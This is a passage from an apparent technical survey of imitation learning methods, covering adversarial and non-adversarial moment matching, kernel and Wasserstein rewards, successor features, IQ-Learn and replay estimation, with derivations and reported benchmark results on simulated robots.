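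### Rewards that change every round

In the driver example, the learner starts by taking each route a third of the time. GAIL's best classifier then assigns rewards of 1.03 for left, 0.26 for straight and 0.64 for right. A learner that fully optimised this reward would always go left. The next classifier would assign 0.47 for left and an unlimited reward for the other two routes, since only the expert takes them. These rewards correct the latest policy's mistakes but become misleading once the policy has changed substantially.

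*Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the instability of adversarial imitation to such local rewards and to policies only partly optimised for them. Standard remedies slow the policy and reward updates or dampen the cycling between them. TRPO keeps policy steps small, AdRIL's pool averages over past policies, and Jain and colleagues use decaying learning rates and an optimistic version of the Adam optimiser.

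Diwan and colleagues instead keep one reward throughout training and update it gradually:

$$r_{i+1}=(1-\epsilon)\,r_i+\epsilon\beta\log\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}}{\rho_{\pi_i}}.$$

A classifier estimates the log ratio, and $\beta$ sets the weight on matching the expert relative to entropy. Solving the MDP for each new reward would be slow, so each update improves the policy only within a limited distance of the previous one. Diwan and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is fully optimal for a reward updated with step $\epsilon/(1+\eta)$ instead of $\epsilon$, where $\eta$ is the Lagrange multiplier for the distance limit. This holds because the old policy's log-probabilities equal the old reward up to shaping, so staying near the old policy is equivalent to keeping more of the old reward. The algorithm then corrects the stored reward to use the smaller step, which makes the policy optimal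 for it again. With this correction, a more accurate classifier always helps, even when it is nearly perfect.

On eight simulated locomotion tasks with 20 random seeds each, the method matched or beat all the baselines in most cases, and its aggregate score was 2.4 times that of the previous best methods. GAIL did poorly even with the same limited policy updates, which suggests that correcting the reward was important. But the guarantee of steady improvement assumes exact log ratios, and the best-performing version departs slightly from the theory in how it chooses $\eta$.

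### Bias from episode length

Some discriminator rewards encourage the learner to prolong or shorten an episode regardless of how well it imitates. GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive. Suppose an expert finishes a task in 10 steps. Without discounting, a learner that copies the expert perfectly has $D=0.5$ and earns $10\times0.69=6.9$, while a learner that wanders for 100 steps with $D=0.1$ earns 10.5.

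Using $\log D$ as the reward has the opposite effect, because every step has a negative reward. In a walking task, a learner that copies the expert for 100 steps with $D=0.5$ gets $-69$, while one that falls after 10 steps with $D=0.1$ gets only $-23$. AIRL's reward can have either sign, which weakens this bias but does not remove it.

A better discriminator may eventually correct these incentives, but they can mislead the policy in the meantime. Jain and colleagues avoid the problem by making every episode last 1,000 steps. Another solution is to continue a finished episode in an absorbing state with its own learned reward. In an undiscounted IPM game, the designer can include a constant function in the reward class. Its sum over an episode is proportional to the number of steps, so matching it makes the learner's average episode length equal the expert's.

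### Baselines called "moment matching"

Papers that report results for "moment matching" do not always use an IPM. Jain and colleagues compare their method with a baseline of that name, credited to Swamy and colleagues, but replace the IPM with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Their version of the baseline also uses only states, not actions. It did worse than another adversarial method whose discriminator takes pairs of successive states as input, and Jain and colleagues attribute the difference to that extra information. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how well IPM objectives perform.

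They justify the replacement by citing *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022), which they say found it better than or comparable to GAIL. But that paper describes its moment-matching method as GAIL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence replaced by a general IPM. The method also adds a gradient penalty, soft actor-critic and optimistic updates, so comparing it with the original GAIL would not isolate the effect of the objective.

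Methods that minimise the same distance can behave differently. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) compares two discriminators for the Wasserstein distance. One is an ordinary critic whose output can be any real number. The other produces only non-negative scores, and a second network keeps them from growing too large. The paper reports that the choice between them significantly affects training stability.

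## Matching moments without training a discriminator

For some reward classes, a formula gives the witness, or worst-case reward, directly from the data. The learner applies this formula after each policy update instead of training a discriminator.

### A formula for the witness

For rewards $w\cdot\phi$ with $\|w\|_2\le B$, the witness points along the vector of feature mismatches, $\Delta=\mu_E-\mu(\pi)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $w\cdot\Delta$ is at most $B\|\Delta\|_2$, and it reaches this limit when $w=B\Delta/\|\Delta\|_2$. Putting this witness back into the game leaves an ordinary minimisation of $\|\Delta\|_2$. For a policy with parameters $\theta$, the direction that reduces the squared distance fastest is

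$$-\nabla_\theta\,\tfrac12\big\|\mu_E-\mu(\pi_\theta)\big\|_2^2=\Delta\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\mu(\pi_\theta),$$

which is the policy gradient for the reward $\Delta\cdot\phi$ with $\Delta$ held fixed.

In the driver example, the features are $x$ and $x^2$, and the learner picks each route a third of the time. The expert's moments are $(-0.3, 0.9)$ and the learner's are $(0, 0.67)$, so $\Delta=(-0.3, 0.23)$. The rewards are 0.53 for left, 0 for straight and $-0.07$ for right. A learner that fully optimised this reward would always go left. One gradient step of size 1 on a softmax policy instead cuts the distance between the two sets of moments from 0.38 to 0.32. The reward shrinks along with the mismatch, so small steps settle at the expert's 60/10/30 split.

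With a 1-norm ball, the witness uses only the worst-matched feature, so the reward can switch abruptly from one feature to another as the policy improves.

### Kernel rewards

An exact witness doesn't help if the features are poor. In *Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding*, Kim and Park (2018) tested linear methods that used the raw state and action values as features. These methods did badly on simulated robots with many joints, so they replaced the feature list with a kernel.

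The derivation hardly changes. In a kernel space, the value of a function at a point is an inner product, $f(z)=\langle f, k(z,\cdot)\rangle$. The average of $f$ over a distribution is therefore the inner product of $f$ with the average of $k(z,\cdot)$. The gap is the inner product of $f$ with the difference between the expert's and the learner's averages, so the best $f$ of limited norm points along that difference:

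$$f^*(z)\;\propto\;\mathbb E_{X\sim\pi_E}\big[k(X,z)\big]-\mathbb E_{Y\sim\pi}\big[k(Y,z)\big].$$

AdRIL later used the same reward but pooled all earlier trajectories instead of using only the latest ones. The linear kernel $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)$ recovers Abbeel and Ng's 2-norm class. A polynomial kernel of degree $d$ compares moments up to order $d$. With a Gaussian kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

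The choice of kernel also affects how the learner approaches the match. When the learner takes each route a third of the time, the kernel $\exp(-(x-y)^2/2)$ gives rewards of 0.12 for left, $-0.09$ for straight and $-0.14$ for right. The learner goes straight far too often and right only slightly too often, yet right gets the lowest reward because it is close to straight and far from left. This distortion is temporary, since all the rewards reach zero at the expert's proportions.

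Kim and Park's generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL) alternates between running the policy and improving it with TRPO on the reward above. Its kernel is the sum of two Gaussians. One has a width equal to the median squared distance between expert and untrained learner points, and the other uses the median among expert points alone. The wide kernel guides a learner that is still far from the expert, and the narrow one picks up small differences later. Scoring a batch takes one kernel evaluation for every pair of points, which is 200 million per round with 10,000 points each from the expert and the learner, but on a graphics processor the whole method took about as long as GAIL.

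Kim and Park kept Ho and Ermon's policy networks, TRPO settings and nine control tasks, so the comparison with GAIL is fairly well controlled. Both methods performed close to the expert when there were many demonstrations. With few demonstrations, GAIL got much worse on Reacher, Walker and Ant while GMMIL did not, and the largest difference was 41%. GAIL was also sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate, a setting that GMMIL does not have.

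An exact witness also lets the learner update the policy several times per batch. After each update, GMMIL can reweight the old trajectories by the ratio of new to old action probabilities and recompute the witness without running the policy again. With five updates per batch, GMMIL remained stable on all six robot tasks, while GAIL made no meaningful progress on many of them. Ant was the only task where GMMIL was slower with five updates than with one.

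Both the distance and the way of finding the witness changed, so we cannot tell from the experiments how much each change contributed. Kim and Park expect the maximum mean discrepancy's weakness in high dimensions to cause problems with camera images, though it caused none with the humanoid's 376 state variables.

### An upper bound in place of the adversary

The witness for the Wasserstein distance has no simple formula. But the distance is also a minimum over all plans for moving probability from one distribution to the other, so any plan gives an upper bound. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) fixes a simple plan in advance and trains the policy to make the resulting bound small. This avoids a min-max problem, because finding a good plan and training the policy are both minimizations.

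Each of the $D$ demonstrated state-action pairs starts the episode with weight $1/D$, and each of the learner's $T$ steps has weight $1/T$. When the learner takes a step, the algorithm greedily matches that step's weight to the nearest demonstrated pairs that still have weight, then removes the matched weight from those pairs. The step's cost $c$ is the matched weight times the distance, summed over those pairs, and its reward is $5\exp(-5Tc/\sqrt n)$, where $n$ is the number of state and action variables.

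Greedy matching can produce a poor pairing because it matches each state without accounting for later ones. Suppose the demonstration contains the positions $-1$ and $0.9$, and the learner passes through 0 and then 1. The algorithm pairs 0 with 0.9 and must then pair 1 with $-1$, for an average distance of 1.45. The best pairing gives 0.55. In the experiments of Dadashi and colleagues, however, the bound stayed close to the true distance.

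Using up the weight forces the learner to reproduce all of the expert's behaviour. Suppose the expert passes six of an episode's ten trees on the left, goes straight into one and passes three on the right. If the learner always goes left, its first six turns match the expert's at distance 0, but the seventh has to pair with "straight", at distance 1, and the last three with "right", at distance 2. If the weight were not used up, always going left would get a perfect score. Dadashi and colleagues tried that variant, and performance fell significantly on Ant, Walker and HalfCheetah.

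However, the bound compares single episodes with the demonstrations, so it can penalise a learner that randomises between episodes. If each episode has only one tree, always going left has an average distance of 0.7 from the demonstrations, while the expert's own 60/10/30 policy averages 0.9, so the method would teach the learner always to go left. This matters much less in long episodes that visit many states, as in running tasks.

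Dadashi and colleagues compared the method with cloning and with discriminator actor-critic (DAC), a version of GAIL that reuses old data. They tested six simulated robots with 1, 4 or 11 demonstrations, keeping only every twentieth step of the demonstrations for five of the robots. Their method outperformed DAC on four robots, matched it on one and did worse on the simple reaching task. It taught the humanoid to run from a single demonstration, scoring above 7,000. Earlier work had counted a score of 5,000 as success, which corresponds to standing. DAC failed on the humanoid even after an exhaustive search over its settings, but it needed fewer steps to learn on three of the other robots. The two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms.

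The designer must supply a distance between state-action pairs instead of a reward class. Dadashi and colleagues divide each variable by its standard deviation in the demonstrations. Leaving out this scaling reduced performance sharply on every robot except Hopper. For a door-opening task with only video demonstrations, they learned the distance by training a network to align frames from 25 recordings. A simulated hand then opened the door consistently.

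### Successor features

GMMIL needs new trajectories for every batch because its witness depends on the learner's current average behaviour. Successor feature matching (SFM), a method by Jain and colleagues, estimates that average from old data. SFM uses the 2-norm ball and its formula again, but a neural network learns the features.

The successor features of a policy are the expected discounted totals of future features after a given state and action:

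$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^\infty\gamma^k\phi(s_{t+k})\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\,a_t=a\Big].$$

They play the part of an action value for every feature at once. Under the reward $w\cdot\phi$, the action value is just $w\cdot\psi^\pi(s,a)$.

Like action values, successor features satisfy a recursion, $\psi^\pi(s,a)=\phi(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[\psi^\pi(s',a')]$, where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the policy's action there. Temporal-difference learning trains a network to make the two sides agree, by reducing

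$$\big\|\phi(s)+\gamma\,\psi_{\text{old}}(s',a')-\psi(s,a)\big\|_2^2$$

on stored transitions, with a slowly updated copy of the network as $\psi_{\text{old}}$. Transitions from earlier policies remain useful because the environment's response to an action does not depend on who chose it. Only $a'$ has to come from the current policy.

The learner's moments are the average of $\psi^\pi$ over starting states, which would use only one state per episode. Jain and colleagues prove a formula that uses every transition. With $\bar\psi(s)$ for the average of $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ over the policy's actions in $s$,

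$$\mu(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,s')}\big[\bar\psi(s)-\gamma\,\bar\psi(s')\big].$$

When step $t$ of a trajectory has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, the term $-\gamma\bar\psi(s_{t+1})$ at each step cancels $\bar\psi(s_{t+1})$ at the next, leaving only $(1-\gamma)\bar\psi(s_0)$ in the sum. This holds whichever policy produced the trajectory.

The proof depends on those discounted weights. If the learner samples transitions uniformly from episodes of 1,000 steps, with $\gamma=0.99$, the starting state gets a weight of only about 0.1, and the formula returns roughly the average of $\bar\psi$ over all visited states. For a steady gait, that average is probably close to the value of $\bar\psi$ at the starting state, but in a task whose beginning differs from the rest, the learner would be comparing different quantities.

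### The policy gradient and the missing expert actions

The witness is $w=\mu_E-\mu(\pi)$, and the policy follows the gradient

$$w\cdot\mathbb E_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;\psi^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

where the states come from the stored data. A similar formula covers deterministic policies. In an adversarial method, every change to the discriminator makes the learned action values out of date, and the learner needs time to correct them. Here a new $w$ gives new action values at once, since $\psi^\pi$ does not depend on $w$. The network for $\psi$ still has to keep up with changes in the policy.

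One round of training has five steps:

1. Run the policy and store the transitions.
2. Recompute the expert's moments from the demonstrations, using the current features.
3. Update the successor features on one batch of stored transitions.
4. Estimate $w$ from a second, independent batch, and update the policy.
5. Update the features $\phi$.

The separate batch in step 4 keeps the gradient unbiased, because the gradient multiplies two estimates that would otherwise share their sampling errors.

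The method uses the expert's demonstrations only in step 2, where it averages $\phi(s)$ over the demonstrated states. If $\phi$ depends only on the state, the learner doesn't need the expert's actions, so it can learn from video or motion capture. But it also cannot detect differences that show up only in the actions. For example, it could not distinguish an expert who values low motor effort from one who doesn't if both produced the same movements.

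The learner can measure the mismatch without the true reward, so it can also use the mismatch to choose which policy to keep. TD7, the reinforcement learning algorithm on which Jain and colleagues based their main version, saves the policy with the highest return so far, but they save the one whose moments are closest to the expert's.

### Learned base features

Jain and colleagues tried six ways of producing $\phi$, and trained five of them alongside the policy. The table shows the returns they report for each simulated robot in the DeepMind Control suite, a standard set of tests, averaged over that robot's tasks.

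| Features | Training task | Cheetah (2 tasks) | Quadruped (4) | Walker (4) | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 654 | 605 | 452 | 553 |
| Autoencoder | reconstruct the state | 762 | 639 | 747 | 707 |
| Hilbert | make distances reflect the steps between states | 681 | 210 | 786 | 534 |
| Inverse dynamics | predict the action from two successive states | 765 | 155 | 850 | 555 |
| Adversarial | separate expert and learner | 593 | 781 | 750 | 731 |
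| Forward dynamics | predict the next state from features and action | 797 | 793 | 834 | 810 |

Forward-dynamics features did best overall and were the only ones that worked well on all three robots. Inverse-dynamics features were slightly better on Walker but nearly useless on the four-legged Quadruped, where Jain and colleagues think the action is hard to infer. Adversarial features did best on two of the four Quadruped tasks, but they needed the gradient penalty and decaying learning rate that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

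None of these training tasks guarantees that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the features. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this, and hope that features which distinguish many behaviours will be rich enough. In the driver example, the position $x$ identifies the route exactly, so a network could use it to reconstruct the state or predict the next one. But $x^2$ is not a multiple of $x$, so a learner can match the mean of $x$ and still hit the tree. Such a failure is less likely with 128 learned features, but it is possible even when the mismatch is small.

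### Results from one demonstration

In the main experiment, each method received one demonstration from a policy trained on the true reward and then took a million steps in the simulator. Jain and colleagues ran every method with ten random seeds. SFM's average return, scaled between the returns of a random policy and the expert, was 16% higher than the best competitor's.

Three of the competing methods also learn without expert actions: the Jensen–Shannon baseline called "moment matching"; GAIfO, whose discriminator takes pairs of successive states as input; and OPOLO, which combines a discriminator with a network that predicts the expert's actions. The table again shows averages of the unscaled returns, and the last column gives results with TD7 replaced by TD3, its weaker predecessor.

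| Method | Expert actions | Cheetah | Quadruped | Walker | All ten | All ten, TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | yes | 224 | 168 | 67 | 139 | |
| IQ-Learn | yes | 4 | 240 | 63 | 122 | |
| OPOLO | no | 833 | 315 | 801 | 613 | |
| "Moment matching" | no | 839 | 630 | 511 | 624 | 420 |
| GAIfO | no | 831 | 564 | 709 | 676 | 562 |
| SFM | no | 797 | 793 | 834 | 810 | 793 |

SFM had the highest return on six of the ten tasks. Much of its lead came from the four-legged robot. All three adversarial methods had slightly higher returns than SFM on Cheetah, and OPOLO's return was close to SFM's but lower on Walker.

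The results with the weaker optimiser are the strongest evidence for SFM. SFM's average fell by only 2%, while GAIfO's fell by 17% and that of the "moment matching" baseline fell by a third, mostly on Quadruped. A learner that doesn't have to keep up with a changing discriminator seems to depend less on the quality of its reinforcement learning algorithm.

The choice of features matters at least as much as the absence of an adversary. With random, Hilbert or inverse-dynamics features, SFM would have performed worse than all three adversarial methods. Jain and colleagues compared the features on the same ten tasks they used to compare SFM with its competitors, so the 16% may be somewhat optimistic for a new task where the best features are unknown.

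The TD7 and TD3 versions learn deterministic policies, which suit these experts but not an expert who randomises, such as the driver. A version with a randomised policy and an entropy bonus averaged 775.

SFM does not solve exploration. The witness rewards features that the expert has more of than the learner, but a learner that has never reached a state with those features has no data on how to get there. Jain and colleagues suggest adding an exploration method or restarting episodes from the expert's states. Unlike trust-region IRL, SFM also does not end with a usable reward function, because its witness shrinks to zero as the moments match.

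### IQ-Learn and a formula for the policy

SFM has a formula for the adversary's best response. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, use a formula for the learner's. They start from the same entropy-regularised game as GAIL, in which the learner's best response to a reward is a softmax of its soft action values $Q$. They then make $Q$ the unknown instead of the reward. Each $Q$ corresponds to exactly one reward,

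$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a),$$

and to one policy, $\pi(a\mid s)=\exp(Q(s,a)-V(s))$. The game becomes a single maximisation,

$$\max_Q\;\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\Big[h\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]\big)\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\big[V(s_0)\big],$$

where the first average is over demonstrated pairs and $h$ is a concave function that discourages large rewards. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in $Q$, so it has no misleading local maxima if $Q$ can be any function.

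If $h(r)=r$ and the rewards are unlimited, the telescoping identity behind SFM's moment formula turns the second term into an average of $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ over the expert's states. The objective is then the average of $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, the log-probability of the expert's actions, which is behavioural cloning. Information about the environment therefore enters only through the limit on the reward. As before, bounding the reward's size gives total variation and bounding its slope gives the Wasserstein distance. A squared penalty gives the $\chi^2$ divergence.

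IQ-Learn therefore has no adversary but keeps the entropy term and a partition function for each state. The sum in $V$ is easy to compute with a few discrete actions. With continuous actions it becomes an integral, so IQ-Learn trains a second network to approximate the softmax policy and alternates between updating that network and $Q$. It also needs the expert's actions, because it evaluates $Q$ on them. *LS-IQ* (2023), a later variant that fits the recursion for $Q$ by least squares, trains an inverse-dynamics model to predict the expert's actions when they are missing. OPOLO also relies on an inverse-dynamics model, which Jain and colleagues suspect caused its poor results on Quadruped.

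Results for IQ-Learn conflict. Garg and colleagues reported scores three to seven times those of earlier methods on Atari games and, with a single demonstration, better results than earlier offline methods. Jain and colleagues found that it did worse than behavioral cloning in their tests. But their tasks were different, and their settings may not have suited IQ-Learn, so the low score is weak evidence against the method.

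Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, remove the alternation between reward and policy updates altogether. They first train a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action in small steps, to imitate the expert. The policy thereby learns the gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to the action. For a maximum-entropy expert, this equals the gradient of $Q$ with respect to the action, up to scale and a correction for a reference policy. The method fits $Q$ to the gradient, estimates $V$, corrects both by an offset for each state, and then computes the reward from them.

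Across six maze and manipulation tasks, this took 0.4 to 1.9 hours, usually a third to a half of the time the fastest alternative needed. IQ-Learn, a non-adversarial method, took 6.9 to 14.9 hours. In the smallest maze it took five times as long as the adversarial method AIRL, so avoiding an adversary does not by itself save computation.

Chen and colleagues' method does not match moments, and it lacks some of the advantages of moment matching. It needs the expert's actions, it assumes that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model, and its estimate of $V$ again averages an exponential over sampled actions. Its results got worse as the number of demonstrations fell to a half and then a quarter. Chen and colleagues cite SFM but did not test against it, so their method, which was faster than IQ-Learn and AIRL, may not be faster than SFM.

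## How many demonstrations and how much reinforcement learning are needed

Moment matching uses demonstrations to estimate the expert's moments, and interaction with the environment to find a policy with the same moments. A learner with too few demonstrations may perfectly match inaccurate estimates. Even if the estimates are accurate, it may never find a policy that matches them without enough interaction. In this section, a task again lasts $T$ steps without discounting, $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $S$ is the number of states.

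### Matching the noise in the demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations is far too pessimistic, but a learner that treats the averages in its demonstrations as exact still wastes data. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* shows this with a two-state problem. In a version of that problem, an agent starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability. The expert's action sends it to either state with equal probability, and it stays there until the end. In $s_2$ the agent can also take a second action that always keeps it in $s_2$. From the second step on, each step earns 1 in $s_1$ and nothing in $s_2$.

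Suppose that half of 100 demonstrations start in each state, but that by chance 55 of them end up in $s_2$. The chance of 55 or more doing so is 18%. Cloning copies the expert's action in both states, so it makes no mistake. But a moment-matching learner can reproduce the 55% by taking the second action a fifth of the time when it starts in $s_2$. This creates a mismatch in actions at the first step but removes a mismatch in states at every later step. If the reward class contains all bounded functions, the change reduces the total mismatch whenever $T$ is at least 4. With $T=100$, the learner's expected return falls from 49.5 to about 44.6.

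These chance deviations shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, so halving the loss takes four times as many demonstrations. The paper proves that, on a similar problem, empirical moment matching has an imitation gap of order $T/\sqrt N$ with constant probability.

Cloning has to guess in states that appear in no demonstration, whereas a moment-matching learner can look for an action that leads back to the demonstrated states. If the expert is deterministic, the chance of being in a state with no demonstration at a given step is of order $S/N$. Cloning can guess wrongly at each of the $T$ steps, and each wrong guess can lose up to $T$, so its gap is of order $ST^2/N$ in the worst case.

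### Replaying the expert's actions

Replay estimation reduces the noise by using a simulator to generate more trajectories from actions that the learner has already seen the expert take:

1. Split the demonstrations into two parts.
2. Clone the expert from the first part. Give each state and time step a score $M(s,t)$ between 0 and 1 for how reliable the clone is there.
3. Run the clone many times in the simulator.
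4. Weight step $t$ of every trajectory by $P_t = M(s_1,1)\cdots M(s_t,t)$, which is close to 1 only if the clone was reliable at every step so far.
5. Estimate the expert's moments by combining the replayed trajectories with the second part of the demonstrations, and match the result.

For a test function $f$, the combined estimate is

$$\frac1T\Big(\mathbb E_{\text{replay}}\sum_t P_t\,f(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb E_{\text{part 2}}\sum_t(1-P_t)\,f(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

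In the two-state problem, the demonstrations cover both states, so the clone is reliable in both. A few thousand replays bring the share of trajectories in $s_2$ very close to 50%, and the learner no longer benefits from taking the second action.

The remaining sampling noise comes from trajectories that have reached a state with no demonstration. Their probability is at most of order $ST/N$. If an event has probability $p$, the error in its frequency over $N$ demonstrations is about $\sqrt{p/N}$. Spreading that probability over $S$ states adds a factor of up to $\sqrt S$, and there are $T$ steps to sum over, so the gap is of order

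$$T\sqrt{S\cdot\frac{ST}{N}\cdot\frac1N}=\frac{ST^{3/2}}{N}.$$

The table shows the three rates for 10 states and 100 steps, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the maximum return is 100.

| Method | Imitation gap | $N=1{,}000$ | $N=10{,}000$ | $N=100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | $ST^2/N$ | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Empirical moment matching | $T\sqrt{S/N}$ | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
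| Replay estimation | the smaller of $ST^{3/2}/N$ and $T\sqrt{S/N}$ | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

Replay estimation does better than ordinary matching once $N$ exceeds $ST$, or 1,000 here. Cloning does as well as ordinary matching only once $N$ reaches $ST^2$, or 100,000. Training with both cloning and ordinary matching and keeping the better policy does not achieve the replay rate, because both methods do badly on average when a coin toss at the start decides whether the learner faces a problem that is hard for cloning or one that is hard for matching.

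The rate for cloning applies even if the expert uses a separate rule at each step. With $A$ actions, there are $A^{ST}$ deterministic policies of this kind, but only $A^S$ that use a single rule throughout. In the bound of Foster and colleagues, the error scales with the logarithm of the number of policies. This logarithm is $T$ times smaller for a single rule, so cloning's rate improves to about $ST/N$. That is better than the replay rate in the table, so a designer who knows that the expert's rule doesn't change over time may not need replay.

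For large state spaces, *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* proves a bound that equals, up to constants, ordinary matching's gap times the square root of cloning's gap per step. With the table's values for 10,000 demonstrations, this gives $3.2\times\sqrt{10/100}\approx1$, the same as the tabular rate. The proof assumes that the clone's parameters are close to the expert's and that the expert rarely visits states where two actions are nearly tied.

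Replay averages out randomness in the environment but not in the expert. The driver's only randomness is in the choice of route, so a cloned driver would reproduce the route frequencies in the demonstrations, including any chance deviations from the driver's true frequencies. Replay also needs an accurate simulator.

### Tests of replay estimation

The researchers tested replay estimation on simulated robots in tasks of about 1,000 steps. They trained five clones from different starting weights and used the largest disagreement between any two to score the clone's reliability. With 12 demonstrations of a walking robot and 100 replayed trajectories, replay estimation nearly matched the expert, while ordinary moment matching made little progress. Replay also helped on noisy versions of the walking task and a hopping task, with 6 to 18 demonstrations. After publication, the researchers tuned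 the baseline further and fixed bugs in their own code, which narrowed replay estimation's advantage on the noisy tasks but did not remove it.

In another test, the robot started with a tiny random velocity, whereas in the demonstrations it always started at rest. Cloning did worse than both moment-matching methods.

The theory does not explain these gains. With 1,000 steps, the tabular rates favour replay only above 1,000 demonstrations, even with just one state. The first walking task was also nearly deterministic, so there was little environmental noise to average out. The researchers suspect that random starting positions provided enough variation for replay to help.

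### Searching a tree

Even with the expert's exact moments, a learner may have to search for a long time. One example is a tree in which every step offers a choice of left or right and every path ends at a different leaf. The expert always goes left, and each function in the reward class gives a reward of 1 at a single leaf and 0 elsewhere. With 30 steps there are about a billion leaves. A reinforcement learning algorithm gets no information from a path that ends at the wrong leaf, so it has to try paths until it happens to find the reward.

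*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) uses this tree to prove that standard IRL can need on the order of $A^T$ interactions to come within half of the best possible return. The result applies whether the policy or the reward changes slowly, because both kinds of algorithm solve a reinforcement learning problem each round.

Yet the tree is an easy imitation problem, because one demonstration shows the whole path and behavioral cloning copies it. Standard IRL makes the problem hard by using the demonstrations only to choose a reward, and not to guide the search for a policy.

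Swamy and colleagues propose to remedy this by starting the learner from states in the demonstrations. In the tree, the learner starts at the expert's last decision, tries both actions and keeps the one that leads to the reward. It then starts one decision earlier, tries both actions there and follows each with the choice it has already learned. Working backward this way, it has learned the entire path after 60 trials.

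### Working backwards from the last step

Moment matching by dynamic programming (MMDP) applies this idea to an unknown reward. It trains a separate policy for each time step, beginning with the last:

1. Start the learner in a state that the expert visited at step $t$.
2. Take a random action, then follow the policies already trained for the later steps. Repeat this many times.
3. Choose the policy for step $t$ that minimises the worst-case difference between the expert's actions and its own, counting everything that happens afterwards.
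4. Move to step $t-1$.

Write $G_f(s,a)$ for the average total of $f$ from step $t$ onwards if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the trained policies then take over. The game in step 3 is

$$\min_\pi\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1T\Big(\mathbb E_{s,a\sim\pi_E}\big[G_f(s,a)\big]-\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_E,\,a\sim\pi}\big[G_f(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

Each game needs at most about $T^3A^2\log(|\Pi||\mathcal F|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ interactions to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, where $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal F|$ are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards. This bound is polynomial in $T$ but can still be very large. With two actions, 100 steps, 1,000 candidates of each kind and 95% confidence, guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 takes about $3\times10^{16}$ interactions over all the games, ignoring constants. The corresponding tree has about $10^{30}$ leaves.

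MMDP and cloning both compare actions on the expert's states, but MMDP also simulates what later policies do. In an example from Swamy and colleagues, the expert stays in the middle row of a three-row path, and the aim is to keep out of the bottom row. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step slips down a row 10% of the time, and all later policies go straight. Cloning goes straight at the first step, as the expert does, and loses about 10 units of reward on average over 100 steps. Because the slip appears in its simulated runs, MMDP can learn to move up a row first, so that a slip only takes it back to the middle.

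This advantage disappears if the reward class contains the negative of the true reward, as Swamy and colleagues assume elsewhere, because the adversary can then penalise the detour for doing better than the expert's action.

### One policy for every step

Training a separate policy for each of 1,000 steps is impractical. No-regret moment matching (NRMM) instead trains one policy over many rounds:

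1. Pick a random time step and start the learner in a state that the expert visited then.
2. Take a random action and follow the current policy to the end. Repeat this many times.
3. Find the reward on which the expert most outperforms the current policy over whole trajectories.
4. Use this reward to score the actions tried in step 2, add the scores to those from earlier rounds, and retrain the policy on all of them.

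"No-regret" means the policy's average regret shrinks towards zero. Retraining on the scores from all rounds, with an entropy bonus, is one way to achieve this.

The adversary in step 3 could compare only the parts of trajectories after each reset, but that would be noisier. Swamy and colleagues calculate that if rewards at different steps are independent and have equal variance, the variance of the comparison is $(T-1)/2$ times as large for a $T$-step task, or about 50 times as large when $T = 100$.

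### The return of compounding errors

MMDP and NRMM both guarantee an imitation gap of at most $\varepsilon T^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average training error. Ordinary reward matching guarantees a gap that grows linearly with $T$. The bound for MMDP and NRMM is quadratic because they train the learner on the expert's states, as behavioral cloning does.

CLIFF shows that this bound is tight, for the same reason as in off-Q matching. With 100 steps, only one reset in a hundred puts the learner at the first step, so a 10% chance of falling there adds only 0.001 to its average training error. Training from the real start would have revealed the problem, because the error would have been 0.1.

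A third algorithm, FILTER, therefore mixes the two, starting from an expert state with probability $\alpha$ and from the normal start otherwise. Its gap is at most the smaller of $\varepsilon T^2$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RL}}T$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{RL}}$ is the error measured from the normal start. This bound does not guarantee that mixing makes either error small. Swamy and colleagues explain that a stronger result is hard to prove because a policy that does well on a mixture of starting states may not do well on each kind.

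The researchers tested FILTER on three simulated walking and running robots and on two versions of a large maze that a four-legged robot had to cross. For the three robots, each method received 25 demonstrations. Cloning can match the expert with that many, so they made these tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. FILTER found good policies significantly faster than ordinary moment matching in four of the five environments, over ten runs each. Starting from expert states half the time worked best for the three robots, which also have to practise getting up to speed. In the mazes, where exploration is harder, starting from expert states every time worked best.

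The maze results depended on more than resets. Both FILTER and the ordinary matcher began with a period of cloning, and both trained on expert data alongside their own. Later experiments suggest that training on the expert data was essential.

### Mixing expert data into training

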